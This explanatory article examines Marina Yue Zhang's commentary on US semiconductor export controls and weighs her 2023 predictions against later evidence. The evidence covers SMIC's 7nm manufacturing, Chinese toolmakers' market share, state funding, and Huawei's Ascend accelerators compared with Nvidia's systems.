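# Marina Yue Zhang on US chip export controls and China's semiconductor self-reliance

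## Zhang's work and the US controls it addresses

Marina Yue Zhang is an associate professor at the Australia-China Relations Institute of the University of Technology Sydney. Zhang writes about US restrictions on China's access to advanced computer chips, and about how Chinese firms and the Chinese state respond. The restrictions are mostly export controls, which require a government licence to sell listed goods, software or services to given countries or firms. In June 2023, as Japan prepared to introduce its own controls, Zhang (2023) asked whether such measures would contain China or help it become self-sufficient sooner, meaning able to meet its needs from domestic supply. Zhang expected some of both, since the controls were hurting Chinese chipmakers but also pushing Chinese firms to rely on one another in a way they had long avoided.

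Zhang came to chips from the study of innovation. The University of Technology Sydney staff profile *Marina Yue Zhang* lists a first degree in biological sciences from Peking University, an MBA and a PhD from the Australian National University, and earlier posts at Tsinghua University, UNSW and Swinburne. Zhang researches latecomer catch-up, or how firms and countries that enter an industry late close the gap with its leaders, in fields from biopharmaceuticals to electric cars. Zhang wrote *Demystifying China's Innovation Machine* (Oxford University Press, 2022) with the innovation scholars Mark Dodgson and David Gann.

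Zhang's 2023 article recounts three earlier shifts in the chip industry. Manufacturing first moved from the United States to Japan. Japan later kept materials and equipment while manufacturing and packaging went to South Korea and Taiwan. In the third shift, South Korea specialised in memory and displays and Taiwan in contract manufacturing, while China took on packaging and older kinds of chip. Each shift allowed latecomers to enter the industry, with generous financial support from their governments. Zhang sees the US controls as a possible fourth disruption of this kind, although Washington does not intend them to help China.

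Zhang's main writings on chips include:

- October 2022: *A ‘moonshot’ strategy of manufacturing semiconductors*, a commentary for the blog of the Australian Institute of International Affairs, on whether Australia should build a chip industry.
- June 2023: the opinion article in *The National Interest* that poses the question above.
- April 2024: an opinion article for East Asia Forum by Zhang, Dodgson and Gann (2024), on how to keep technological rivalry from ending in full separation.
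- February 2025: a book chapter by Zhang (2025) in *Technology Rivalry Between the USA and China*, a volume that Peter C.Y. Chow edited.

Most of these are short commentaries for general readers; the university lists the 2023 article as a twelve-minute read and the 2024 one as five minutes. In them, Zhang argues from figures and examples and doesn't set out a replicable method. The longest piece is the 38-page chapter. In its abstract, Zhang describes US policy as an effort to contain China's technological rise and introduces the phrase "techno-geopolitical uncertainty" for the unpredictability that fast innovation and strategic manoeuvring between states bring to cross-border collaboration. The chapter also covers countermoves by the Chinese state and Chinese companies.

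### How a chip is made

Engineers design chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which they use to lay out billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Many firms design chips but don't manufacture them. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI accelerators (chips that train or run AI models), sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. Taiwan's TSMC is the largest foundry in the world, and SMIC is the largest in mainland China.

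The foundry builds the design in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. A machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coating. Other tools then etch material away or deposit new material, and cleaning tools remove the residue before the next layer. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times. Finer patterns fit more transistors into the same area. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing, or process node, in nanometres (nm), and a 7nm process is more advanced than a 14nm one. The number is now a trade label and doesn't correspond to any single measurement on the chip.

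How fine the pattern can be depends heavily on the wavelength of the light. The better deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193nm light, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5nm. Zhang notes that the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, while both ASML and Japan's Nikon make immersion DUV machines. Immersion machines sharpen the image by putting water between the lens and the wafer. A foundry without EUV can still print fine features by exposing one layer several times, with a different part of the pattern each time, but each extra exposure takes time and adds another chance of a defect.

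Defects lower the yield, the share of chips that work, and yield largely determines cost. If a finished wafer costs $10,000 and carries 60 chips, each usable chip costs about $208 when 48 of them work and about $556 when only 18 do. This is why Zhang stresses the difference between being able to make a chip and being able to mass-produce it. In the last step, packaging, a factory cuts up the wafer, tests the chips and mounts them. An accelerator's package usually also holds stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which can feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy.

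No country does all of this alone. In the 2022 commentary, Zhang put Taiwan's share of chip manufacturing at 64 percent, South Korea's at 16 percent and China's at 10 percent. The United States, with 47 percent of the overall market by Zhang's 2023 figures, is strongest in design and core intellectual property. A government that wants to keep advanced chips from China can therefore restrict finished chips, design software, memory, chipmaking machines or foundries abroad, and over four years Washington has restricted all of them.

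### The first US rules and the allies' controls

The series begins on October 7, 2022, with a package from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) covers chips, supercomputers, tools and people. Exporters now needed a licence to send China certain high-performance chips or items bound for a Chinese supercomputer. BIS also extended its authority over some goods that foreign companies make outside the United States, including goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. Nobody may sell controlled items to the foreign organisations on this list without a licence.

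For chip factories, the test was what they produced. The licence requirement applied to supplies for any plant in China that made one of the following:

- logic chips (processors) at 16nm or 14nm or below, with transistors that stand up from the silicon surface;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18nm half-pitch or less;
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

BIS reviewed applications to supply Chinese-owned plants with a "presumption of denial" and those for multinational-owned plants case by case. US citizens and companies also needed a licence to support production at such sites. Much of the industry fell outside these thresholds. Cars, appliances and power supplies mostly use chips from older nodes, and a Chinese factory that made only those chips could keep buying much of its equipment.

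Ten days later, in the Australian commentary, Zhang called Washington's clampdown "crippling" to China's ambitions in high-end chips, but expected China's share of the market for older ones to grow quickly. The idea that the controls also create a window of opportunity for China's advanced chipmakers appears only in the June 2023 article, published a little over eight months later.

A US ban on chipmaking tools would have had limited effect if Chinese foundries could buy equivalents from Japan or from the Dutch company ASML. The Japanese news agency Jiji Press reported in *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) that Washington had asked Japan and the Netherlands to take similar steps. On May 23, 2023, Japan's trade ministry issued regulations on 23 items, and the rules took effect on July 23. Exports to China need an individual permit, while exporters to 42 countries and regions, including the United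 States, South Korea and Taiwan, follow a simpler procedure. The regulations, which the Washington think tank CSIS translated in *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), don't name China as a target. Zhang inferred that China was the target because it took close to 40 percent of Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment in 2021, and the difference in procedures supports this inference.

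Zhang also expected immersion DUV machines to come under restriction. Four days later, on June 30, 2023, the Dutch government announced a licence requirement for exports of certain advanced chipmaking equipment to destinations outside the European Union, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Netherlands to introduce supplemental export controls for advanced semiconductor production equipment* (2023). The requirement took effect on September 1. The Dutch government widened it from September 7, 2024, citing security in the official notice, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024).

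The 2024 change was modest, since ASML already needed a Dutch licence for its NXT:2000i and later immersion machines, and a US one for two older models, the 1970i and 1980i. The Dutch government took over licensing for the two older models. Export Compliance Daily's *Netherlands Expands Chip Equipment Controls* (2024) reported that ASML called this a technical change and expected no effect on its finances.

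### Closing gaps, 2023 and 2024

The October 2022 chip rule identified restricted chips partly by interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with others. A designer could therefore slow a chip's connections, keep its processing power, and sell it to China. BIS dropped the bandwidth criterion on October 17, 2023. Under the new test, described in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), a chip needs a licence if it exceeds either the old performance threshold or a new limit on "performance density", roughly performance per unit area of silicon. The density limit makes it harder to get round the rule by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones.

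The same package extended the licence requirement for controlled chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the buyer is. A Chinese firm could no longer avoid the requirement by buying through a Singapore subsidiary. BIS also added more types of chipmaking tool, put 13 Chinese entities on the Entity List and gave foundries a list of warning signs that a customer might be a front for a restricted chip designer. It asked for public comment on the risks of "infrastructure as a service" (rented computing), but a rule on this took three years to appear.

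The Biden administration issued its last big package of chipmaking controls on December 2, 2024. *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists controls on 24 types of manufacturing equipment, three types of software tool and high-bandwidth memory. It also lists 140 additions to the Entity List, including Chinese toolmakers, chip factories and investment companies. Restricting memory was a shrewd choice, because a Chinese designer with a good processor still needs high-bandwidth memory to build a competitive accelerator. The Bureau of Industry and Security also claimed authority over certain foreign-made tools bound for China if they contain any US-origin chip, which is a broad condition because most modern machinery contains many chips.

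The stated purpose had also changed. In 2022 officials spoke of weapons, surveillance and supercomputers. The 2024 release still mentions military uses, but one of its two stated objectives is "impairing the PRC's development of an indigenous semiconductor ecosystem". Zhang's word "containing" is a fair description of the 2024 rule, though it was a contestable reading of the first one. The change also makes the question from 2023 more important, because a policy intended to block self-sufficiency would fail by its own standard if it hastened it.

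### Loosening and tightening, 2025 and 2026

After that, US policy alternated between tightening and easing. In January 2025 the outgoing administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said that it would not enforce it. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies, then suspended the measure for a year that November. The suspension now runs to January 10, 2027, under *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). In January 2026 BIS eased its licensing policy for Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips. In May 2026 it reminded exporters that the 2023 rule on Chinese-owned firms abroad remained fully in force, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) reports. Because the strength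 of the controls has varied from year to year, it is harder to test any claim about their effect on China, including Zhang's.

The controls had never stopped a Chinese company that could not buy an accelerator from renting time on one in, say, a Malaysian data centre. BIS had taken the view in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network did not fall under the export rules, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

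On November 16, 2026, BIS moved to close the remote-access loophole. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the official text, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a leading accelerator of 2023, scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Sites that operate as one linked system count together. The official text uses "super intelligence" where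 earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", in line with a presidential order.

Data centres that already served such customers above that level have until mid-February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect on November 19, to obtain a licence. Commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers or posts for social media users, are exempt.

Two other parts of the rule address other ways to obtain the same chips. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. US-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS also made it harder for foundries and packaging firms to show that an advanced chip from a designer in certain countries falls outside the strictest controls. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

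Chinese companies that train AI models in South-East Asia lose out first, as The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) pointed out. How much they lose depends on how many licences BIS grants, since it will judge data-centre applications case by case. The rule's text may also change after public comment closes on January 19, 2027.

Beijing objected at once. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "economic coercion", and the commerce ministry warned of countermeasures, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). China had taken none by November 25, when The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reported that it was waiting to see how Washington would enforce the rule. China had also extended a pause in its own export curbs on gallium, germanium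 and antimony. In June 2023, Zhang had named critical minerals as a likely means of retaliation, in that case against Japan.

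## Chokepoints and China's distance from self-sufficiency

Zhang's account of how the controls hurt China depends on the idea of a chokepoint. A chokepoint is a product or technology that a rival needs, cannot soon replace, and can get only from a few suppliers, who may cut off supply. Zhang adds that the party using the chokepoint must have "monopolistic control" over it, and compares the tactic to a kung fu master's single sword stroke at an opponent's throat. Chinese officials use a similar image, which the Economics Observatory, a British research website, translates as "stuck in the neck". According to Zhang, China identified 35 technologies and products in 2018 that could become chokepoints, including advanced chipmaking tools and materials.

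Large imports alone don't meet this condition. China imported $385 billion of chips in 2024, more than any other good, including oil, according to *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), congressional testimony by a former White House official who wants tighter controls. But several countries make ordinary chips, so a buyer who loses one supplier can usually find another at some cost, whereas only ASML sells EUV machines.

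The United States needs Dutch and Japanese help to block China's access to immersion DUV machines. Zhang attributes the monopoly to "the United States and its allies", so it holds only as far as the allies agree. In 2023 Zhang expected that restricting these machines could cause a "significant upheaval" in Chinese chipmaking. The Dutch did restrict some of them, but by McGuire's figures China bought 90 immersion machines from ASML in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. Those 90 made up 70 percent of ASML's worldwide sales of these machines that year.

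To show a chokepoint in use, Zhang cites Japan's 2019 restrictions on exports of three materials to South Korea, imposed during a trade dispute between the two US allies. In Zhang's account, the restrictions disrupted the whole semiconductor value chain. Japanese companies hold more than half the market in 14 of the 19 core chipmaking materials, so South Korea's strength in memory chips did not protect it. Zhang doesn't say how much output South Korea lost, so the episode is better evidence that a leading chip producer can be vulnerable to such restrictions than of how much damage they do.

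### The 2023 estimates and later figures

In June 2023, Zhang said China was not very ready to do without foreign suppliers. She measured readiness by domestic substitution, the share of a given input that Chinese buyers get from Chinese suppliers.

CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* has the most useful later figures on tools. Some of the best evidence on design software comes from *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner's (2026) teardown of a recent Huawei phone processor for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

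| Segment | Zhang, June 2023 | Other and later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Most segments | Domestic substitution below 5% | Chinese toolmakers had 14% of their home market in 2023 (McGuire) and 35% in 2025 (CSIS) |
| Lithography | Below 1% | China still relies on foreign machines (Economics Observatory); a laboratory has reportedly built an EUV prototype (CSIS) |
| Etching | About 10% | 40% in etching and thin-film deposition (CSIS) |
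| Design software | Huawei unable to update its foreign software | Huawei designs 7nm-class chips with domestic tools (Ahmad and Wagner) |
| Photoresist | Japan has over 85% of the world market | Zhejiang province aims to develop its own within five years (CSIS) |

The figures in the first row measure different things, so they don't show a sevenfold rise. Zhang's 5 percent describes most individual segments, including materials and software, while the 14 and 35 percent are shares of the whole market for chipmaking machines, where a few strong segments can raise the overall share. Even so, 14 percent in 2023 is hard to reconcile with Zhang's description of 10 percent in etching as notable progress, so Zhang's 2023 estimates were probably somewhat low or based on older data. The increase is still large on a consistent measure. CSIS puts Chinese toolmakers' share at 10 to 15 percent before the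 controls, 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent a year later.

Most of this growth probably comes from tools for older nodes, as CSIS acknowledges. The Chinese toolmaker Naura, for instance, reportedly supplies 60 percent of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces for SMIC's 28nm production. The machines counted in Chinese toolmakers' market share may also depend on imported parts, since these companies still buy components from Japan and other US allies, according to McGuire.

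A chip factory needs every type of tool, and the weakest one limits how advanced its chips can be. McGuire estimates that a plant with only Chinese equipment could probably make 90nm chips, which first went on sale in 2004. Two years earlier, Zhang was a little more optimistic. She judged that Chinese lithography and etching machines could together produce chips at 65nm or better at scale, using repeated exposures. By this measure China had made little progress, although its toolmakers' average share had more than doubled.

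Lithography is the reason China remains far from self-sufficiency. Zhang wrote that Shanghai Microelectronics, China's contender, made machines that could support mass production only at 90nm or above. CSIS cites reports that former ASML engineers have since built an EUV machine in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, using parts from older ASML models. That would be a remarkable feat, but a prototype is far from a machine that a factory can run all day. McGuire notes that ASML's chief executive said in late 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years from matching the company's best technology, though ASML is not a neutral judge.

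China's chip design software has improved more than Zhang expected. In 2023 she knew of reports that Huawei was developing its own tools but doubted how well they would work or sell. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that Huawei had working domestic tools even for its 7nm phone processor of 2023. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, written just after that phone appeared, reported that industry officials thought Huawei had more likely used a pirated copy of American software. Huawei had announced 14nm tools only that March, and outsiders had not verified them. The disagreement matters less for newer chips, since Huawei has now gone years without American updates. But its latest processor still shows signs of limited tools. Ahmad and Wagner found one library of standard cells, the ready-made blocks from which engineers assemble a design, where TSMC's comparable process offers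 two. They attribute this to a smaller customer base and a more limited choice of software.

Other Chinese companies could still buy American design software, over which the United States had near-monopoly control. Washington tested this chokepoint in May 2025 by restricting sales to China, which had its own chokepoint in rare earths. Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang (2025) write in *Semiconductors* that Washington lifted the restrictions in July in return for faster Chinese shipments of rare earths.

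The photoresist figure measures Japan's share of world supply, which doesn't directly show China's dependence. Zhang describes that dependence only in words, saying that China had made progress with low-end photoresist but imported almost all of the high-end kind from Japan.

China missed its own goal for finished chips by a wide margin. The government's Made in China 2025 programme aimed for domestic chips to meet 70 percent of demand by 2025. CSIS puts the result at about 30 percent, while the Economics Observatory cites an expectation of 50 percent. According to Duchâtel and colleagues, chips were the only one of the programme's ten priority areas to miss their targets. *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026) reports a forecast of 66 percent self-sufficiency in advanced nodes by 2035, which would still leave China dependent on foreign suppliers for about a third of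 its advanced chips.

### SMIC and the 7nm phone

Zhang was most wrong about SMIC. The June 2023 article says that SMIC claimed it could in theory make 14nm chips with its DUV machines, but was "a considerable distance" from mass production. On August 29, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7nm processor. James reported in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that the analysis firm TechInsights took one apart and confirmed that SMIC had made the chip with its second-generation 7nm process.

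SMIC took much longer than two months to make this leap. McGuire cites a report from August 2019 that it had begun 14nm production. It was selling 7nm chips by July 2022 at the latest, and perhaps a year earlier, according to CSIS. Those first 7nm chips were for mining cryptocurrency and were easier to make than a phone processor because they lacked its dense blocks of fast memory. Still, they were on sale well before Zhang wrote.

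The distinction between making a chip and mass-producing it probably doesn't save Zhang's claim. According to CSIS, Huawei expected to sell about 40 million phones in 2023, roughly half of them with the new 7nm chips. That was a sales projection, and Huawei may have accepted a poor yield, but 20 million processors would be mass production in any ordinary sense.

SMIC did this with foreign equipment. From December 2020, US policy was to refuse SMIC items "uniquely required" for chips at 10nm and below, but very little equipment was unique to those chips. Industry sources told CSIS that factories can sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of their equipment between these nodes and older ones. Between November 2020 and April 2021 alone, US officials approved licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers. Industry experts told CSIS that Chinese toolmakers together could not produce even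 10 percent of the types of advanced equipment that a 7nm plant needs. Zhang was therefore right that China depended on foreign equipment, but underestimated what SMIC could do despite that dependence.

### How SMIC prints finer lines, and what it costs

A DUV machine cannot print lines much less than about 80nm apart in one exposure. Repeated exposures can produce finer patterns if they line up precisely. For its finest features, SMIC uses a method that depends less on precise alignment. It prints a row of temporary ridges, coats their sides with a thin film, and removes the ridges, leaving two lines of film for each ridge. Repeating the process gives four. According to Ahmad and Wagner's reconstruction, SMIC's latest process turns a printed pattern with a spacing of 128nm into transistor fins (upright strips of silicon) about 32nm apart. Further exposures then cut the lines to shape.

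All this takes extra rounds of coating, etching and cleaning, and more masks, the plates that carry the pattern, so the same machines produce fewer wafers a month. Each new pattern must also line up with those already on the wafer, and small errors add up. If every pass spoiled 1 percent of the chips, 82 percent would still work after 20 passes, but only 55 percent after 60. EUV avoids many of these passes. TSMC was mass-producing 7nm chips without EUV by 2018, as CSIS notes, but later adopted it for its speed and reliability.

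SMIC's most advanced process in commercial use is N+3, a third generation of its 7nm technology. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified it in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. Ahmad and Wagner measured N+3's density at about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, a process that does use EUV. One layer of N+3's wiring is finer than in the Intel chips now on sale, although Ahmad and Wagner warn against making much of a single measurement. N6 is several generations old, and TechInsights found that N+3 falls well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes.

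The gap is wider in energy efficiency. According to Ahmad and Wagner, one of Apple's low-power processor cores does 20 percent more integer work on 1 watt than Huawei's fastest core does on 4.5 watts. They blame both SMIC's manufacturing process and Huawei's core designs.

There is no good public figure for N+3's yield. A TechInsights analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware expected "significant yield challenges" because of the tight wiring. That is a judgement based on the chip's structure, and outsiders cannot determine the yield from a finished phone.

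Estimates of China's capacity to make advanced chips differ widely. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) summarises a Nikkei report that China makes fewer than 20,000 wafers a month at 7nm and 5nm class. SemiAnalysis modelled close to 50,000 a month for SMIC's advanced nodes in 2025, Tom's Hardware reported. The estimates may differ partly because of what they count as advanced, since US rules include 14nm and 16nm. The industry site AnySilicon gives SMIC's total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 as the equivalent of 1.097 million 8-inch wafers a month, or about 490,000 of the 12-inch wafers used for advanced chips. On these figures, advanced chips account for roughly 4 to 10 percent of SMIC's capacity.

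Chinese chip designers are competing for SMIC's 7nm capacity. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) argue that this capacity is a more immediate limit on China's effort to replace Nvidia than design skill. The government wants 100,000 wafers a month within one or two years, and some of Nikkei's sources spoke of another 500,000 by 2030. SMIC will not supply all of them. According to Ahmad and Wagner, the government is making SMIC license its two latest processes to its smaller rival Hua Hong. Hua Hong is expected to make several thousand 7nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

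SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with 90.8 percent of it from China, as Ma (2026) reported for the state-run Global Times in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. In *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, Hsiao (2026) concludes from Chinese foundries' results in the first half of the year that they can fill their factories and make money at older nodes, largely from Chinese customers, but that lithography, high-end measuring tools and the leading edge remain out of reach.

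### State money

The Chinese state invests in chips mainly through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, which began in 2014. Zhang put the fund's total investment by 2023 at $51 billion and pointed out that the world's chip industry had spent $71 billion on research and development in 2021 alone. The fund's investment averaged less than $6 billion a year over nine years.

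The comparison shows that one state fund could not match the research of an entire global industry. It doesn't show that China spends too little on research, because an investment fund also pays for factories and machines, and companies pay for research out of their own revenue. The Big Fund is also only part of China's state support. CSIS cites an estimate of $150 billion in public funding since 2014–15, nearly three times the $52.7 billion that the US CHIPS Act authorised in 2022.

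Zhang also used ASML to argue that specialised toolmakers depend on a global network of customers. Zhang wrote that ASML "only garnered about 6.5 billion euros in 2022", less than 2 percent of the chip industry's revenue, but didn't specify whether the figure was revenue or profit. It looks too small for revenue, since ASML sold more than $11.5 billion of equipment to China alone in 2024, by McGuire's figures. If it is profit, the percentage understates ASML's size by comparing one company's profit with a whole industry's sales. The argument about the network doesn't depend on the figure.

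The Big Fund's third phase, which came after Zhang's article, roughly doubled the fund. It is worth more than 344 billion yuan ($47.1 billion), which the Economics Observatory describes as more than the first two phases combined. Zhang gives a higher dollar figure for the earlier money, $51 billion, probably because of a different exchange rate. At 6.75 yuan to the dollar, $51 billion is about 344 billion yuan, while the newer conversion uses a rate of about 7.3.

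China cannot buy EUV machines at any price because ASML isn't allowed to sell them there, but it can pay the extra cost of making chips without them. James argued in 2023 that repeated patterning could take SMIC to 5nm and perhaps 3nm, with lower yields and higher costs, and that China could disregard profit if it wanted the chips for national security.

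## Huawei's Ascend chips, Nvidia and the split into two technology systems

In 2023 Zhang mostly asked which machines and materials China could make itself, but by 2025 was writing more about the technology stack, the layers of chips, software to run them, models and applications that work together in AI. A fast chip is of little use if developers can't easily program it. They usually write a model in a general framework, which passes each calculation to small routines tuned for one make of chip. Nvidia has built up such routines on its CUDA platform since 2007, and a developer who switches to another company's chips has to replace or retune much of that work. Once someone has done this for a popular model, others using the same chips can often reuse the result.

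Zhang therefore gives adoption as much weight as speed. In a commentary that UTS (2025) published on May 16, 2025, Zhang argued that the US-China contest had moved "from strategic containment to bloc formation". The main example was Huawei's Ascend 910C, an AI accelerator that Huawei also sells in the CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 of them. Zhang wrote that Huawei had combined these chips with its own AI software to create an alternative to US platforms, one that would appeal especially to countries shut out of Western technology networks. One bloc would form around Nvidia and ARM, whose processor designs are in most phones, and the other around Ascend and alternatives such as RISC-V. RISC-V fits only loosely in the second bloc, since it is an open standard that began at the University of California, Berkeley, and American companies use it too.

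### The 910C against Nvidia's chips

Zhang called the 910C "comparable to top US offerings" but gave no measurements. On paper, it has about 80 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's H100, a chip announced in 2022. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, cites a finding by DeepSeek researchers that in practice the 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100.

McGuire reports this finding second-hand and not quite consistently. An appendix names the H200 as the comparison chip, and another passage calls the H100 "60 percent better", but if Huawei's chip does 60 percent of the H100's work, the H100 is 67 percent better. News reports in early 2025 said the finding was about inference (running a finished model), so it is a weaker guide to training (developing the model).

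By May 2025 Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips had replaced the H100 as its top offering. A month before Zhang wrote, SemiAnalysis had compared the CloudMatrix 384 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. A petaflop here is a million billion calculations a second with 16-bit numbers.

| Measure | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 |
| Computing power | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops |
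| High-bandwidth memory | 49.2 terabytes | 13.8 terabytes |
| Power use | 559 kW | 145 kW |
| Computing power per accelerator | 0.78 petaflops | 2.5 petaflops |
| Memory per accelerator | 128 gigabytes | 192 gigabytes |
| Power use per petaflop | 1.9 kW | 0.8 kW |

Zhang's statement is wrong about individual chips but defensible about whole systems. One Blackwell chip has more than three times the computing power of a 910C, but Huawei's system has more total computing power than Nvidia's because it contains over five times as many chips. Zhang also claims that the 910C can "run efficiently with more modest hardware", which is hard to reconcile with Huawei's system using more than twice as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same amount of computing.

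Chinese operators can probably afford the electricity. Zhang notes that they pay less for energy than American operators, and McGuire accepts that China at least equals the United States in power generation. The number of chips needed is a harder problem, because each one uses scarce production capacity. McGuire cites estimates that China would make between 200,000 and 400,000 AI chips in 2025. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies, the pieces of silicon that go into the chips, but could complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory.

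Some of that silicon also came from outside China. According to McGuire, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, and nobody outside the companies knows how many 910Cs contain them. The 910C shows that Huawei can design a competitive system, but it is poor evidence that China can manufacture one unaided.

### The 2026 chips and their supply

Huawei concedes that its individual chips are weaker, but The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported its view that networking and other adaptations can compensate. According to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026), the company announced in September 2026 that customers had more than 1,000 910C-based supernodes, its name for these linked systems. If each has 384 chips, that is at least 384,000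 accelerators. McGuire estimated that Huawei would build fewer than 5,000 such systems by 2027 even on generous assumptions, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 comparable racks.

McGuire calculated from Huawei's 2025 roadmap that both versions of the current Ascend 950 would have less total processing performance than the earlier 910C, possibly because SMIC was struggling to make powerful chips in volume. But the 950 can calculate directly in 8-bit floating-point numbers, which have a movable decimal point, while the 910C handles only whole numbers at 8 bits. McGuire acknowledges that total processing performance doesn't reflect the resulting gain in efficiency. The 950DT version also has faster and larger memory, which often matters more than processing power when a chip is running a model.

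The 950s are the first Ascend chips to use memory that Huawei designed, The Straits Times reported. US controls had cut Huawei off from the latest products of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. If a shortage of memory limited output in 2025, a domestic supply may help Huawei more than a faster processor would, though the company has revealed little about how much it can make.

Huawei has also brought forward its next-generation chip, the Ascend 960. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, noted that the training version is now due three quarters early. TechNode reports that this version, the 960DT, is due in the first quarter of 2027, and that a system of 4,096 Ascend 960s would deliver up to 8,000 petaflops of 8-bit computing. That is about 2 petaflops a chip, so in 2027 Huawei would almost exactly match the computing power of the H100, which Nvidia announced in 2022. Each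 chip would have about three times the H100's memory.

Buyers still want more Ascends than Huawei can supply. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent, blaming tight supplies of components, and Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang is back* that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. McGuire's generous forecast puts Huawei's 2026 output at about 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power. Because it counts Nvidia's sales worldwide, that figure is a fair measure of Huawei as a global rival, but the two companies are much closer within China. An analyst at the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research told Kok and colleagues that Nvidia had 55 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2025.

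Huawei is nonetheless looking for customers abroad, including in Malaysia and Egypt. It scheduled the launch of an Ascend 950 cloud service for September 30 in China and November 30 in global markets, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). In late 2025, McGuire had found no evidence that a Chinese company owned and ran a large AI cluster outside China. The foreign market that Zhang described in May 2025 therefore mostly did not exist yet. Exports also leave Huawei with fewer chips for its customers in China.

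### DeepSeek and domestic chips

DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company whose R1 model attracted worldwide attention in January 2025, relied on Nvidia chips at the time. Sun and Zhang (2025) wrote that it had got around US restrictions by stockpiling downgraded Nvidia chips before Washington banned them. Zhang (2026) saw a change in DeepSeek V4, released on April 24, 2026, which reportedly worked closely with chips from Huawei and its smaller Chinese rival Cambricon, tying domestic chips more directly to Chinese AI development.

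That is true of running the models. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for this at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times. For training, DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still relied largely on Nvidia in September 2026. Training is harder to move to Ascends because thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks and one failure can interrupt them all, while a data centre running models can divide users' requests among separate groups of chips. McGuire describes Ascends as substantially less reliable than Nvidia's chips.

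Cambricon has added fairly little computing power so far. McGuire estimates that 300,000 of its best chips would provide only 12 percent as much computing power as Huawei's 2025 output under the generous forecast.

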